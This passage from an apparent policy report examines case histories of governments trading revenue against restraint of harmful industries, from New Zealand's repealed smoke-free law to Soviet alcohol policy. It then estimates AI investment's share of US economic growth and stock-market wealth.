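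Actual policies can also be temporary. Angola, Nigeria, Egypt and several other countries have reduced fuel subsidies, but they later reversed the cuts, or inflation or a falling currency cancelled them out. Reforms last longer when governments make credible promises to spend more on other public benefits, according to *Understanding Fossil Fuel Subsidies around the World with Paasha Mahdavi*, an interview with the magazine Resources.

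### Where the tobacco and fossil-fuel results differ

In both industries, governments in greater need of money taxed consumers more. American states with weaker budgets had higher cigarette taxes, and countries with more government debt had higher gasoline taxes. The results differ where the industry already provided a lot of money. States with more tobacco revenue spent more on tobacco control, but countries with more oil had cheaper gasoline.

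The difference makes sense if governments choose policies partly for the revenue they bring. Cigarette taxes are one of the main sources of tobacco revenue, so a state that wants more of it has to make smoking more expensive, which discourages consumption. An oil state earns most of its money from foreign buyers, so it can do without a gasoline tax at home, even though cheaper fuel encourages consumption. Its citizens may also expect cheap fuel as their share of the oil wealth.

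Voters and institutions could also produce this pattern. Rich democracies might tax both cigarettes and gasoline heavily because their citizens care more about health and the environment, or because their tax offices work better. Mahdavi and colleagues accounted for income, debt and fossil fuels, and found that democracy and the quality of government made no clear difference to gasoline taxes. But Tørstad and colleagues found that democracies made more ambitious climate pledges, so the influence of voters and institutions may depend on the policy.

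### Separating dependence from its causes

Tobacco farming shows how comparisons between governments can mislead. Sloan and Trogdon found that states that grew more tobacco had lower cigarette taxes, as one would expect if they were protecting the industry. But when a state's tobacco harvest grew or shrank, its tax did not change accordingly. A long history of tobacco farming may have made voters more tolerant of smoking, regardless of the size of the current harvest. Alternatively, legislatures may respond too slowly for the effect to appear in 13 years of data.

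Researchers usually try to remove such differences by adjusting for income, political institutions and other characteristics, but this can also remove part of the effect they want to measure. If oil money keeps a government undemocratic, as Andersen and Ross found for the period since about 1980, and undemocratic governments make weaker climate pledges, then some of oil's influence works through the lack of democracy. Tørstad and colleagues compared countries with similar levels of democracy, which leaves that influence out. But without this adjustment, they might have blamed oil for the effects of dictatorships that arose for other reasons.

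Their measure of dependence is also approximate. Coal, oil and gas can make up a large part of an economy without the government relying on them for revenue. Norway, an oil exporter with high gasoline taxes, is an obvious exception in the gasoline study. This may be because it keeps its petroleum income out of the yearly budget, or because it is rich and well governed. None of the four studies directly measures how hard it would be for a government to replace the revenue, which in theory matters as much as the amount.

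A convincing test would start with a change in dependence that the government did not choose and that was unrelated to its attitude to the harm. A jump in the world price of a resource might qualify, if some governments gained much more from it than others. The researcher would then follow, for several years, policies that raise money, such as cigarette taxes, and policies that reduce sales without raising money, such as bans on tobacco advertising. If dependence matters, the governments that gained most should become slower to ban advertising but no slower to raise the tax. Public attitudes could not easily explain that result, because voters who dislike smoking would probably want both policies.

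National policy is where a state's income from the American settlement is really at risk, so a researcher could look there for an effect by checking whether officials from states that relied most on the payments were more likely to oppose federal measures against smoking. The researcher could also check whether opposition was weaker in states that had sold their payments outright. Even a real effect might be hard to detect, because there are only 46 settlement states and few federal measures large enough to threaten their income.

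## Case histories of governments choosing between revenue and restraint

Case histories can sometimes show what ministers knew, and what reasons they gave, when they chose between revenue and restraint, which statistical comparisons cannot. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Britain delayed or reversed limits on tobacco, gas and gambling, respectively, because of the money at stake. British India gave up its opium trade with China. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up much of their alcohol revenue, though both later resumed collecting it. China accepted a large fall in the value of its technology and tutoring companies before it softened its approach. The questions in each case are how much money was at stake, what the government knew about the harm, what replaced the revenue, and what the government decided.

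### New Zealand's smoke-free generation law

In December 2022 New Zealand's parliament passed a law meant to nearly end smoking. It would have cut the number of shops selling tobacco from about 6,000 to 600 or fewer in July 2024, and removed about 95% of the nicotine from tobacco in April 2025. From 2027 it would have banned sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, raising the legal age every year. Tobacco excise brought in NZ$1.67 billion in 2022/23, according to a Cabinet paper in the Ministry of Health's *Options to repeal amendments to the Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Act* (2024). That was roughly 1.5% of the government's tax revenue.

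New Zealand's Treasury was slow to include the tobacco law's effect on revenue in its forecasts. In May 2023, the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2023) pointed out that the Budget still assumed NZ$1.71 billion in tobacco excise for 2026. The blog roughly guessed that the law would halve this, turning a forecast surplus of NZ$600 million into a deficit of NZ$255 million. The Treasury lowered its forecast shortly before the election that October.

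The election brought in a coalition of the National, ACT and New Zealand First parties. National had planned to pay for part of its promised tax cuts by taxing foreign home buyers, but New Zealand First made it drop that tax, which left a gap of NZ$740 million a year, Newstalk ZB reported. The three parties also agreed to repeal the tobacco measures. When an interviewer asked Nicola Willis, the incoming finance minister, how she would pay for the tax cuts, she listed the smoke-free changes among her funding sources, "with about $1 billion there", according to Newshub's *Nicola Willis admits scrapping smokefree laws will help fund tax cuts* (2023). The Treasury's first estimate for the Cabinet was higher, at NZ$1.5 billion over four years, or NZ$375 million a year, which would have covered about half of the gap.

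Finance ministers rarely say so plainly that they are counting on money from weaker tobacco control, but Willis's remark is better evidence that National welcomed the revenue than that the revenue caused the repeal. She said in the same interview that ACT and New Zealand First had been "insistent". The repeal was already in New Zealand First's manifesto, according to the Gisborne Herald, and in the fiscal plan that ACT issued after the Treasury's new forecast. The newspaper says ACT included it for the revenue, about NZ$1 billion over four years from reversing the nicotine limit alone. So money probably mattered to ACT as well, though the party also dislikes such bans on principle.

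The government gave reasons other than revenue for the repeal. Christopher Luxon, the incoming prime minister, said the law would have fed a black market, according to RNZ's *Smokefree legislation would have driven cigarette black market* (2023). The Cabinet paper added that a few shops with large stocks of tobacco would attract robbers. It listed the extra revenue as a financial consequence, not a reason. But ministers had no new estimate of the health effects to compare with the revenue. The Ministry of Health's *Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Amendment Bill* (2024), a disclosure statement for the repeal, confirms that no cost-benefit analysis was available, because bills in the government's 100-day plan were exempt. The ministry's 2021 analysis of the original measures was still on its website.

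Hoek and Graham DeMello (2025), in *How did Government and Opposition MPs justify and oppose repealing the smokefree endgame measures?*, suspect tobacco industry influence. They reviewed the parliamentary debate and found that government MPs' arguments closely resembled those of tobacco companies, while surveys had found the illegal trade to be stable or shrinking. The resemblance is consistent with industry influence but doesn't prove it, because politicians can arrive at the same arguments independently.

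A modelling study described by PHCC, a public health communication centre, estimated that the law's measures would have raised New Zealanders' incomes by a total of US$31 billion by 2050. The government would have been US$11.5 billion worse off, because it would have lost excise and paid pensions to people who lived longer. The researchers thought the government had many ways to fill that gap.

Parliament passed the repeal in February 2024, before any of the three measures had begun. The repeal has not secured the revenue. Crampton (2026) reported in *Tobacco excise income has plunged* that in March 2026 excise was NZ$164 million below forecast and on track for a full-year shortfall of about NZ$225 million, equal to 60% of the yearly gain the Treasury had expected from the repeal. Crampton thinks either smoking has dropped sharply or, more worryingly, the illegal trade has grown.

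### The Groningen gas field

NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, began extracting gas in the northern Dutch province of Groningen in 1963. By the time production ended, the field had earned the state €363 billion and the two companies €66 billion in profit, according to Natural Gas World. In 1981, the parties negotiating a new government agreed to sell an extra 4 billion cubic metres of gas to pay for their plans.

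Only in 1993 did NAM and the national weather institute acknowledge that extraction also caused earthquakes. For years afterwards, officials treated magnitude 3.9 as the maximum possible, although the study behind that figure gave a 16% chance of a stronger quake. In August 2012, a magnitude 3.6 quake struck near the village of Huizinge and led to thousands of damage claims. The mining regulator re-examined the data, concluded that stronger quakes were possible, and in January 2013 advised the government to cut production as far and as fast as realistic.

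Gas production in Groningen rose instead, to 54 billion cubic metres in 2013. The most detailed account is *Groningers before Gas*, published in 2023 by the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen after it had obtained more than 600,000 documents and questioned ministers under oath. GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, told the economics ministry in spring 2013 that it could still hold the volume down, but officials told it to carry on.

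In January 2014 the Dutch economics minister, Henk Kamp, proposed capping gas production at Groningen at 40 billion cubic metres. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wanted a higher cap, and wrote to Kamp that even a gradual reduction was "an enormous loss for the budget". They settled on 42.5 billion. The year was warm and people used less gas, so Kamp pressed GasTerra to find enough buyers to reach the cap, even though the government had introduced it for safety. Two years later the finance ministry put off building a €500 million plant to add nitrogen to other gas so that Dutch boilers could burn it. The delay made later cuts at Groningen harder.

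Ministers usually defended production by saying that homes would otherwise go cold. The constraint was real, because boilers in the Netherlands and parts of three neighbouring countries needed gas of Groningen's unusual quality, but the committee called the argument a smokescreen. GasTerra had told officials in November 2012 that 20 billion cubic metres of other gas a year could replace Groningen's, and the officials never told Kamp. Each cut the regulator later recommended proved feasible. The companies also lobbied against cuts, but Dijsselbloem's message was about the state's own budget. DutchNews' *Public safety downplayed for profits in Groningen gas fields* (2015) reports that the Dutch safety board had already found that profit came before public safety.

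In 2018, after another strong quake, the cabinet decided to end production by 2030. No new tax had replaced the gas money. State gas revenue had fallen from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017, and the economy had recovered, so giving up the rest was much easier than it would have been four years earlier. Money was still a factor, and officials told the committee they had emphasised the savings on damage claims and house repairs to win over the finance minister. But the courts had also overturned extraction decisions and required the government to give full weight to safety, and a possible criminal case against NAM had made the companies more willing to negotiate.

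The 2022 energy crisis tested the decision. European gas cost more than €1 per cubic metre for much of that year, so another 10 billion cubic metres might have sold for €10 billion or more. Today in the Markets (2023) reported that the government instead limited output to 2.8 billion cubic metres. Revenue alone therefore explains the government's choices in 2013 and 2014 much better than its choice in 2022, when raising output again would have broken a public promise to people in damaged houses.

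Normal production at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands ended in October 2023, according to Offshore Technology. Concerns about gas supply, not revenue, led the Dutch Senate to delay the law to close the field permanently, and senators asked for more permits for a liquefied gas import terminal, NL Times (2024) reported. They approved the law in April 2024. The closure may still cost the state money, because Shell and ExxonMobil have asked arbitrators to decide whether the state owes them compensation, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Dutch Senate Approves Law to Permanently Close Shell, Exxon-Operated Groningen Gas Field*.

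### British betting machines

Fixed-odds betting terminals are touch-screen machines in British betting shops, mostly used for roulette. Until 2019 a customer could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds. Players lost about £1.8 billion a year on them, and a 25% duty on those losses would have raised about £450 million a year for the Treasury. Campaigners and doctors had long linked the machines to addiction and debt.

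In May 2018 the government announced that it would cut the maximum stake to £2, and that it would raise the duty on online gaming to protect the public finances. The replacement revenue would therefore come from another form of gambling. In the October Budget the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, set the new duty at 21%, up from 15%. If online casinos were winning about £3 billion a year from their customers, the extra six points would raise about £180 million. That would have been less than the old machine duty raised, but the government did not need to replace all of it because some players would keep using the machines at lower stakes.

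Hammond also scheduled both the stake cut and the tax rise for October 2019, six months later than campaigners had expected. Tracey Crouch, the minister responsible for gambling, resigned over the delay. Conservative MPs then forced the government to bring the stake cut forward to April 2019 by threatening to vote against it, and the government moved the tax rise to the same date.

Revenue was only one possible reason for the delay. The bookmakers had warned of thousands of job losses, and the government said they needed time to adapt. In July 2019 William Hill announced that it planned to close about 700 shops. The Treasury's wish to make the two changes together affected the date of the restraint but did not prevent it. It also left the Treasury with a larger financial interest in online gambling, which customers can reach at any hour from a phone. In 2025 the government announced that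 the duty on online gaming would rise to 40% from April 2026.

### India's opium trade with China

The opium trade is the clearest early case of a government agreeing to give up a large income from a harmful product. The government of British India ran a monopoly in Bengal. Licensed farmers grew the poppies, state factories processed the opium, and officials auctioned it in Calcutta to merchants who shipped most of it to China. The government also taxed opium from the princely states on its way to port. The monopoly and the tax together brought in about a seventh of Indian revenue around 1880 and well under a tenth by 1907.

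British officials had heard for decades from missionaries and the Chinese government about the harm opium caused. But a royal commission reported in 1895 that opium did much less damage in India than reformers claimed and that India could not afford to lose the revenue. In 1906, the House of Commons passed a motion calling the trade morally indefensible. China then ordered its people to stop growing and smoking opium within ten years.

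Britain and China agreed in 1907 that India would cut its opium exports by 5,100 chests a year from 1908. This was a tenth of the 51,000 chests that China had been taking, so the trade would end in ten years if China reduced its own crop at the same rate. Britain could stop the cuts after three years if China had not kept its side. China cut its crop faster than most British officials had thought possible, and India stopped selling opium for the Chinese market in 1913, ahead of schedule.

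India had expected its opium revenue to fall steadily, and in 1910 it raised duties on alcohol, tobacco, silver and petroleum, partly to cover the loss. But as the supply of opium shrank, merchants bid up the price, and for a few years opium brought in much more than the budget had assumed. If sales fall by 10% and the price rises by 25%, for example, revenue goes up by 12.5%. Restricting supply therefore covered its own cost at first, as raising a cigarette tax can, and gave the government time to find other revenue.

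The decision to end Indian opium sales to China also has less flattering explanations. By 1906 China grew about nine-tenths of the opium it consumed, so Indian opium was losing its market there anyway. MPs in London also risked little, because they answered to British voters while Indian taxpayers made up the lost revenue. Some Indians supported the change regardless. Gopal Krishna Gokhale, a leading nationalist, told the viceroy's council in 1907 that he felt humiliated by an income that came from ruining the Chinese. India went on selling opium to South-East Asia for another two decades and to its own people for longer.

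### American Prohibition and its repeal

Before the First World War, taxes on alcohol provided about 30% of US federal revenue, second only to import duties, so a national ban would have been very hard to afford. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, allowed a federal income tax, and the war turned a small tax on the rich into the government's main source of money. Income and profits taxes supplied nearly 60% of federal revenue in fiscal year 1920. Congress sent the Prohibition amendment to the states in December 1917, and the ban took effect in January 1920.

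The economist Donald Boudreaux and the law professor Adam Pritchard have argued that the income tax made it easier for the federal government to give up alcohol revenue under Prohibition, and that the collapse of income tax receipts in the Depression made it harder. Those receipts fell from $2.4 billion in 1930 to about $750 million in 1933. The Democratic platform of 1932 promised to legalise beer at once "to provide therefrom a proper and needed revenue". Congress did so in March 1933, and the states completed the repeal of Prohibition in December. Alcohol taxes yielded about $259 million in the 1934 fiscal year, around 9% of federal revenue.

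Pierre du Pont, an industrialist who helped lead the campaign to repeal Prohibition, hoped that a revived liquor tax would let the government cut or even abolish the income tax, which had replaced the earlier alcohol duties. His support shows that taxpayers, as well as treasuries, can have a reason to want revenue from alcohol.

Other causes are also consistent with the timing of Prohibition and its repeal. The Anti-Saloon League had spent two decades electing sympathetic legislators, and many states were dry before the federal ban. The First World War made it easy to attack brewers, many of them of German descent, and to argue that grain should go to food. By 1932 voters had seen a decade of gang violence and widespread evasion, and unemployed workers wanted the jobs that breweries would bring. But crime alone would not explain why repeal came when it did, since evasion had been obvious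 for years. The government's need for revenue better explains how quickly repeal came than why it was popular.

A government could also start a ban without replacement revenue. Russia stopped vodka sales in 1914, when the state vodka monopoly supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and entered the First World War with a large budget shortfall.

### Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign

The Soviet Union later repeated this experiment in peacetime. Alcohol provided more than a tenth of state revenue in the early 1980s, and the leadership knew how much it contributed to early deaths, accidents and lost work. In May 1985, two months after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the government cut vodka and wine production, shortened the hours when shops could sell them and soon raised prices sharply. By several accounts, a finance official warned the Politburo about the lost revenue, and Gorbachev accused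 him of wanting to rely on vodka to reach communism.

Official sales of alcohol fell by more than half in three years, but home-distilled spirits replaced some of them, so total drinking in Russia fell by only about a quarter. The health gains were still large, and Russian men's life expectancy rose by about three years between 1984 and 1987. The government lost the tax on every bottle no longer sold, including those that drinkers replaced with home-distilled spirits. Higher prices on the remaining sales recovered only part of the loss. The government had hoped that people would spend their money on other consumer goods, but the planned economy did not produce enough of them.

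During the campaign, the price of oil also roughly halved in 1986, which cut the state's export earnings. The government printed money to cover a growing deficit, and shortages worsened. It relaxed the restrictions in the autumn of 1988.

Budget losses clearly helped to end the Soviet anti-alcohol campaign, but so did other problems. People were queuing for hours, sugar had vanished from shops because home distillers bought it, and some drinkers were poisoning themselves with cologne or industrial alcohol. Local officials had embarrassed the government by uprooting vineyards. A richer state might have given up for those reasons alone, though probably more slowly. The crash in oil prices makes the fiscal effect hard to isolate, because it enlarged the deficit and removed money that might have covered the lost alcohol revenue.

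### China's technology and tutoring companies

China's measures against technology, tutoring and gaming companies from 2020 to 2022 put much more share value at risk than tax revenue. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. The following April they fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. In July 2021 the government ordered companies tutoring children in school subjects to become non-profit and barred them from raising money on stock markets. The next month it limited children to about three hours of online games a week.

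The Chinese government cited a different harm to justify each of its measures against Ant, Alibaba and the tutoring industry. It said Ant was lending on a huge scale with little of its own capital at risk, Alibaba was forcing merchants to sell only through its sites, and tutoring was exhausting children and costing parents so much that they might have fewer of them. Officials did not publish an estimate of what restraint would cost. By March 2022, Chinese technology companies had lost well over $1 trillion in market value. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, lost about 90% of its value and laid off 60,000 people.

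W was enormous, so under the rule for when a government restrains an industry, w must have been small or V large. Several facts suggest that w was small. Many of the shares traded in New York and Hong Kong, and foreigners owned a large part of them. Chinese households kept most of their savings in property and bank deposits, and the government had little to fear from shareholders at an election. V may also have included more than the stated harms. Many observers believe that the Communist Party wanted to remind rich entrepreneurs who was in charge, especially after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Other factors, including rising interest rates and American threats to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges, caused part of the fall in share prices.

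On 16 March 2022, after several days of market panic, a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He promised policies to support share prices and said regulators should finish their work on the internet platforms soon. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares rose by more than a fifth that day. In January 2023, a senior financial official said the campaign to regulate the platforms' financial businesses was largely complete. The tutoring rules stayed in place, though enforcement later eased.

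The timing of the March statement suggests that share prices did worry the leadership once they fell far enough. Concern about growth explains the longer retreat at least as well. Covid lockdowns and a property slump were weakening the economy, urban youth unemployment was about 20% that summer, and technology companies were among the employers young people wanted to work for. Regulators may also have got most of what they wanted.

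### What replaced the money

| Case | Money at stake | Replacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand tobacco | About NZ$375 million a year | Possible, but not arranged | Parliament repealed the law before it took effect |
| Groningen gas | State gas revenue of €15.3 billion in 2013 | No specific source, but revenue shrank in steps | The government delayed cuts, then closed the field |
| British betting machines | About £450 million a year in duty | Higher duty on online gaming | The stake cut took effect in 2019 |
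| Indian opium | Under a tenth of revenue in 1907 | Higher opium prices, then other duties | Exports to China ended in 1913 |
| US alcohol | About 30% of federal revenue before the war | Income tax | The ban lasted from 1920 to 1933 |
| Soviet alcohol | More than a tenth of revenue | Higher alcohol prices, which covered only part | The government relaxed the campaign in 1988 |
| Chinese technology and tutoring | More than $1 trillion in share value | None | The government softened its approach from 2022 |

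Restraint lasted longest where other money arrived early or the loss came slowly. India had both advantages, and Britain had a new tax ready on the day it cut the maximum gambling stake. The Soviet Union had neither, and its anti-alcohol campaign lasted about three years. The American case shows that replacement revenue also has to survive a recession. An income tax can replace an alcohol tax well in a boom, but incomes fall much faster than drinking in a slump, so the government may then want the alcohol tax back.

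A government may choose revenue over restraint even when the loss would be small and gradual. New Zealand's tobacco excise was a small part of its revenue and the government could have replaced it, but the coalition had already promised to cut taxes and had just lost one way of paying for the cuts. The cigarette money was attractive because the coalition's own plans had created a funding gap. A government can thus depend briefly on a source of revenue that would hardly matter to it in another year.

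It is also hard to tell whether replacement revenue causes restraint. Britain raised its online duty because it had decided to cut the stake, and India raised other duties because it had agreed to give up opium, so in both cases the restraint led to the new revenue. The income tax is better evidence because Congress adopted it mainly for other reasons and then used it to pay for a war. But many prohibitionists had supported the tax partly because it would free the government from liquor revenue.

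These cases are well documented because something went wrong or somebody spoke carelessly. New Zealand's finance minister gave a frank interview, and the Dutch parliament could demand private messages because the state had damaged thousands of homes. A treasury that quietly persuades a health minister not to propose a law leaves far fewer records. Lindblom's theory predicts that restrictions will be dropped quietly in this way, so famous conflicts may lead us to underestimate how often revenue prevents restraint. They could also lead us to overestimate it, because governments often pass restrictions that cost them money without any quarrel, and few historians write about those.

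Seven cases chosen in this way cannot show how often governments choose revenue over restraint. The cases also involve very different governing bodies, including the British Parliament of 1906, the Soviet Politburo and a New Zealand coalition. To draw a fairer sample, researchers would list proposed restraints, including those that ministers dropped early, and record the revenue at stake before checking what happened to each proposal.

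## AI's share of US growth and stock-market wealth

Most of the governments in those cases stood to lose revenue. If the United States restrained AI, it could also lose economic growth and share value, the G and W in the rule for when a government restrains an industry. Economists' estimates since 2025 of AI's share of American growth run from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths, and much of the gap arises because only some of them subtract imported equipment.

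### How AI investment enters GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other items, such as investment, include goods made abroad. Suppose a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, a building full of computers that train and run AI models. It pays $75 million for servers from abroad and $25 million to American builders and suppliers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. The foreign servers don't change GDP because the $75 million added to investment is subtracted as imports.

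American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of them and that other companies assemble the servers, often in Asia or Mexico. The United States earns a lot even from an imported server, because much of the price is Nvidia's profit. *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, a Bloomberg article published by NDTV, gives estimates of $239 billion in profit on $410 billion in revenue for Nvidia's current financial year. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the national accounts may not record all such income as exports. If they miss some of it, subtracting the full price of the server removes American output as well as foreign output, which makes the correction for imports too large.

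AI services enter GDP separately from the equipment. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption, and a foreign company's rental of an American data centre is an export. Training a new model can count as investment in research and development. If a car maker buys AI services for its factory, however, they are an input to its cars and add nothing to GDP directly.

The US national accounts don't report AI spending separately. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by US Federal Reserve economists, approximates it by adding up spending on software, computers, data centres and power facilities. These categories also include office laptops and electrical equipment for ordinary factories.

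### Estimates of AI's share of growth

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, wrote in May 2026 that AI had supplied 75% of US economic growth in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, found a basis for this in official statistics. Information-processing equipment, software, and research and development had together added 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2%. That sum includes research and software unrelated to AI and does not subtract imports.

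Soto and colleagues found a contribution less than half as large for the same quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their estimate as 0.73 points, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. The official growth rate was by then 2.1%, so AI's share was about 35%. Without the import correction, AI would have contributed 1.18 points, or 56% of growth. The correction therefore accounts for a little over half of the difference from Sacks's figure, and the choice of categories accounts for most of the rest.

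Subtracting imports can greatly reduce AI's share of growth. For example, if the economy grows by 2% and AI investment contributes 1.5 points before imports are subtracted, it accounts for 75% of growth. If three-quarters of that investment is spent on imports, the domestic contribution is about 0.4 points, or 19% of growth.

The three-quarters figure comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reported his remarks in a discussion on 12 November 2026. He was describing data centres, and applying his figure to software would exaggerate the correction because American companies produce much of their software at home. If data centres make up 1 of the 1.5 points and domestic software and research make up the rest, the domestic contribution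 is 0.75 points, or 37.5% of growth. Furman's own estimate was 0.6 to 0.7 points, about a third of 2% growth.

Furman had earlier produced one of the highest estimates, that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. This doesn't contradict his later estimate, because the 92% was calculated before subtracting imports and covered a period of slow growth, when any given contribution makes up a larger share. Contributions are easier to compare in percentage points than as shares of growth, which have no useful meaning when GDP shrinks. In the first quarter of 2025, for example, American GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% while technology investment, net of imports, added about 0.3 points.

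Two studies estimate AI's share of US growth in the first nine months of 2025. Rubinton and Patro (2026) measured investment in AI-related categories in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. O'Trakoun (2026) reports their result in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* as 0.97 percentage points, or 39% of average growth of 2.5%. These categories include purchases unrelated to AI, so 39% is better treated as a maximum than as a central estimate. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports and put the share at around 20%, though their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15%.

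NDTV cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that AI-related investment supplied half of the roughly 2% US growth in the year to September 2026. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, ING economist Knightley obtained almost the same share for the year to the second quarter by using a broad definition of technology investment and ignoring imports. The share fell to 44% when he included only computers and software, and to 36% when he also counted data-centre construction and subtracted net imports. He settled on about a third because some of the remaining spending was not for AI.

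| Estimate | Period | What it includes | Contribution to growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinton and Patro | January to September 2025 | AI-related investment categories | 0.97 points | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | January to September 2025 | Technology investment minus technology imports | 0.2 to 0.6 points, by quarter | About 20% |
| Sacks, in Bove | First quarter of 2026 | Information equipment, software and all research, before imports | 1.52 points | 75% |
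| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centres and power, after computer imports | 0.73 points | About 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software and data centres, after imports | Not stated | 36% |
| Bloomberg Economics, in NDTV | Year to September 2026 | AI-related investment | About 1 point | About half |
| Furman, in IBTimes UK | Stated in November 2026 | The AI boom | 0.6 to 0.7 points | About a third, if growth is 2% |

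Imports can also make estimates of AI's contribution too low. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the government first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4%, with investment in computers and related equipment rising at a rate of 37.4%. The government later raised the growth figure to 4.3%. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, gives the revised figure and claims that AI was holding growth back, because analysts at the company Euler calculated that imports of AI equipment had subtracted about 1.5 points. Sacks's figure counts equipment purchases without subtracting imports, and Euler's does the opposite. Buying an imported server does not in itself lower GDP, because the purchase counts as investment and offsets the import.

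Figures for a single quarter also vary widely. In the last quarter of 2025, AI investment added about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 after. If AI added 0.7 points in the third quarter of 2026, the upward revision to total growth would by itself have reduced AI's share from 21% to 16%.

### What the economy would lose

AI's contribution to growth can overstate the growth a country would lose if the industry stopped expanding, because the workers, loans and electricity that now go to data centres could go elsewhere. Knightley thinks technology spending has displaced other business investment, which fell year on year for six quarters in a row up to the first quarter of 2026. Rainey reports that data centres have also displaced home building. S&P Global compared investment with its trend from 2011 to 2022 and estimated that GDP was about 0.5 points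 larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would otherwise have been. This estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued.

The government could also replace some of the lost demand. *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, recommends lower interest rates and direct aid to households if a fall in AI spending causes a recession. But late 2026 would be a bad time to cut rates, because inflation was rising and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise them. Krugman, who took part in the discussion with Furman, doubted that the White House and Congress could agree on financial support.

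Some losses would not appear in the investment figures. Carpinelli and colleagues think services from the new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. AI might also make other industries more productive, but Soto and colleagues found little sign of this in the economy as a whole by mid-2026. Reuters' *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026) puts the underlying growth rate at about 2%, with no clear increase yet. A government might therefore value AI mainly for the growth it expects, which makes G much harder to measure.

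### Share prices and household spending

AI's contribution to growth through stock-market wealth depends on how much of the rise in share prices comes from AI and who owns the shares. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 93% and gained nearly $33 trillion in value between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and September 2026. NDTV reports that 20 companies, most of them connected with AI, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rise. Nvidia alone accounted for about 16%. These companies also had other businesses, so not all of their gains came from AI.

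American households own about $40 trillion of company shares, according to Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute. The gains on those shares go disproportionately to the rich. Knightley reports that the highest-income fifth of households holds 72% of the country's wealth, while the bottom three-fifths hold 15%.

That concentration reduces the effect of share prices on spending, because the largest gains from a rise go to the households that spend the smallest fraction of them. Knightley cites a Federal Reserve paper which estimates that the top fifth of households spend 0.8 cents of each additional dollar of wealth and the rest spend about 7.5 cents.

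Estimates of the average effect of wealth on spending range from about 1.5 to 2.8 cents per dollar. Knightley applies the lowest to the $33 trillion rise in household financial assets since late 2022, which gives about $500 billion in spending, or $144 billion a year. This is 0.44% of GDP, but it is a share of GDP rather than a growth rate, so it should not simply be added to the growth estimates in the table. It also includes the whole rise in financial assets as if AI had caused it, even though households have saved money and other shares have gained value. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that AI investment and the spending supported by share gains together add more than one percentage point to growth.

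Bivens estimates that if share prices fell by about a quarter relative to company earnings, households would lose around $10 trillion. His standard assumption is that households cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, so spending would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP. The fall would be about 0.5% of GDP at 1.5 cents per dollar, and about 0.9% at the 2.8 cents cited by econjared, a newsletter by the economist Jared Bernstein. Bivens adds that the loss of wealth would be only half as large, relative to the economy, as the one between 2006 and 2009. Much of that earlier loss was in housing, which affects spending at least twice as strongly as shares do.

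Furman agrees that a crash need not cause a recession, since stock-market falls alone have rarely caused one. In October 1987, American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day and no recession followed. The risk would be greater if a crash also stopped companies from investing or borrowers from repaying loans. In the same discussion, Bernstein worries that AI companies depend on opaque borrowing and on circular deals, in which they finance one another's purchases. The Economic Policy Institute expects investment to fall along with share prices, since both depend on the same hopes of profit. G and W are therefore linked, so a restraint that disappointed investors could reduce both.

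W may still influence a government more than its effect on spending would justify. Many shareholders in American companies can vote the government out, an option that shareholders in China's technology companies did not have.

### Markets after the September 2026 call

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow development of its most advanced models. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards and more international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown* notes that Amodei was asking companies to allow more time for testing and safeguards, not to stop training models.

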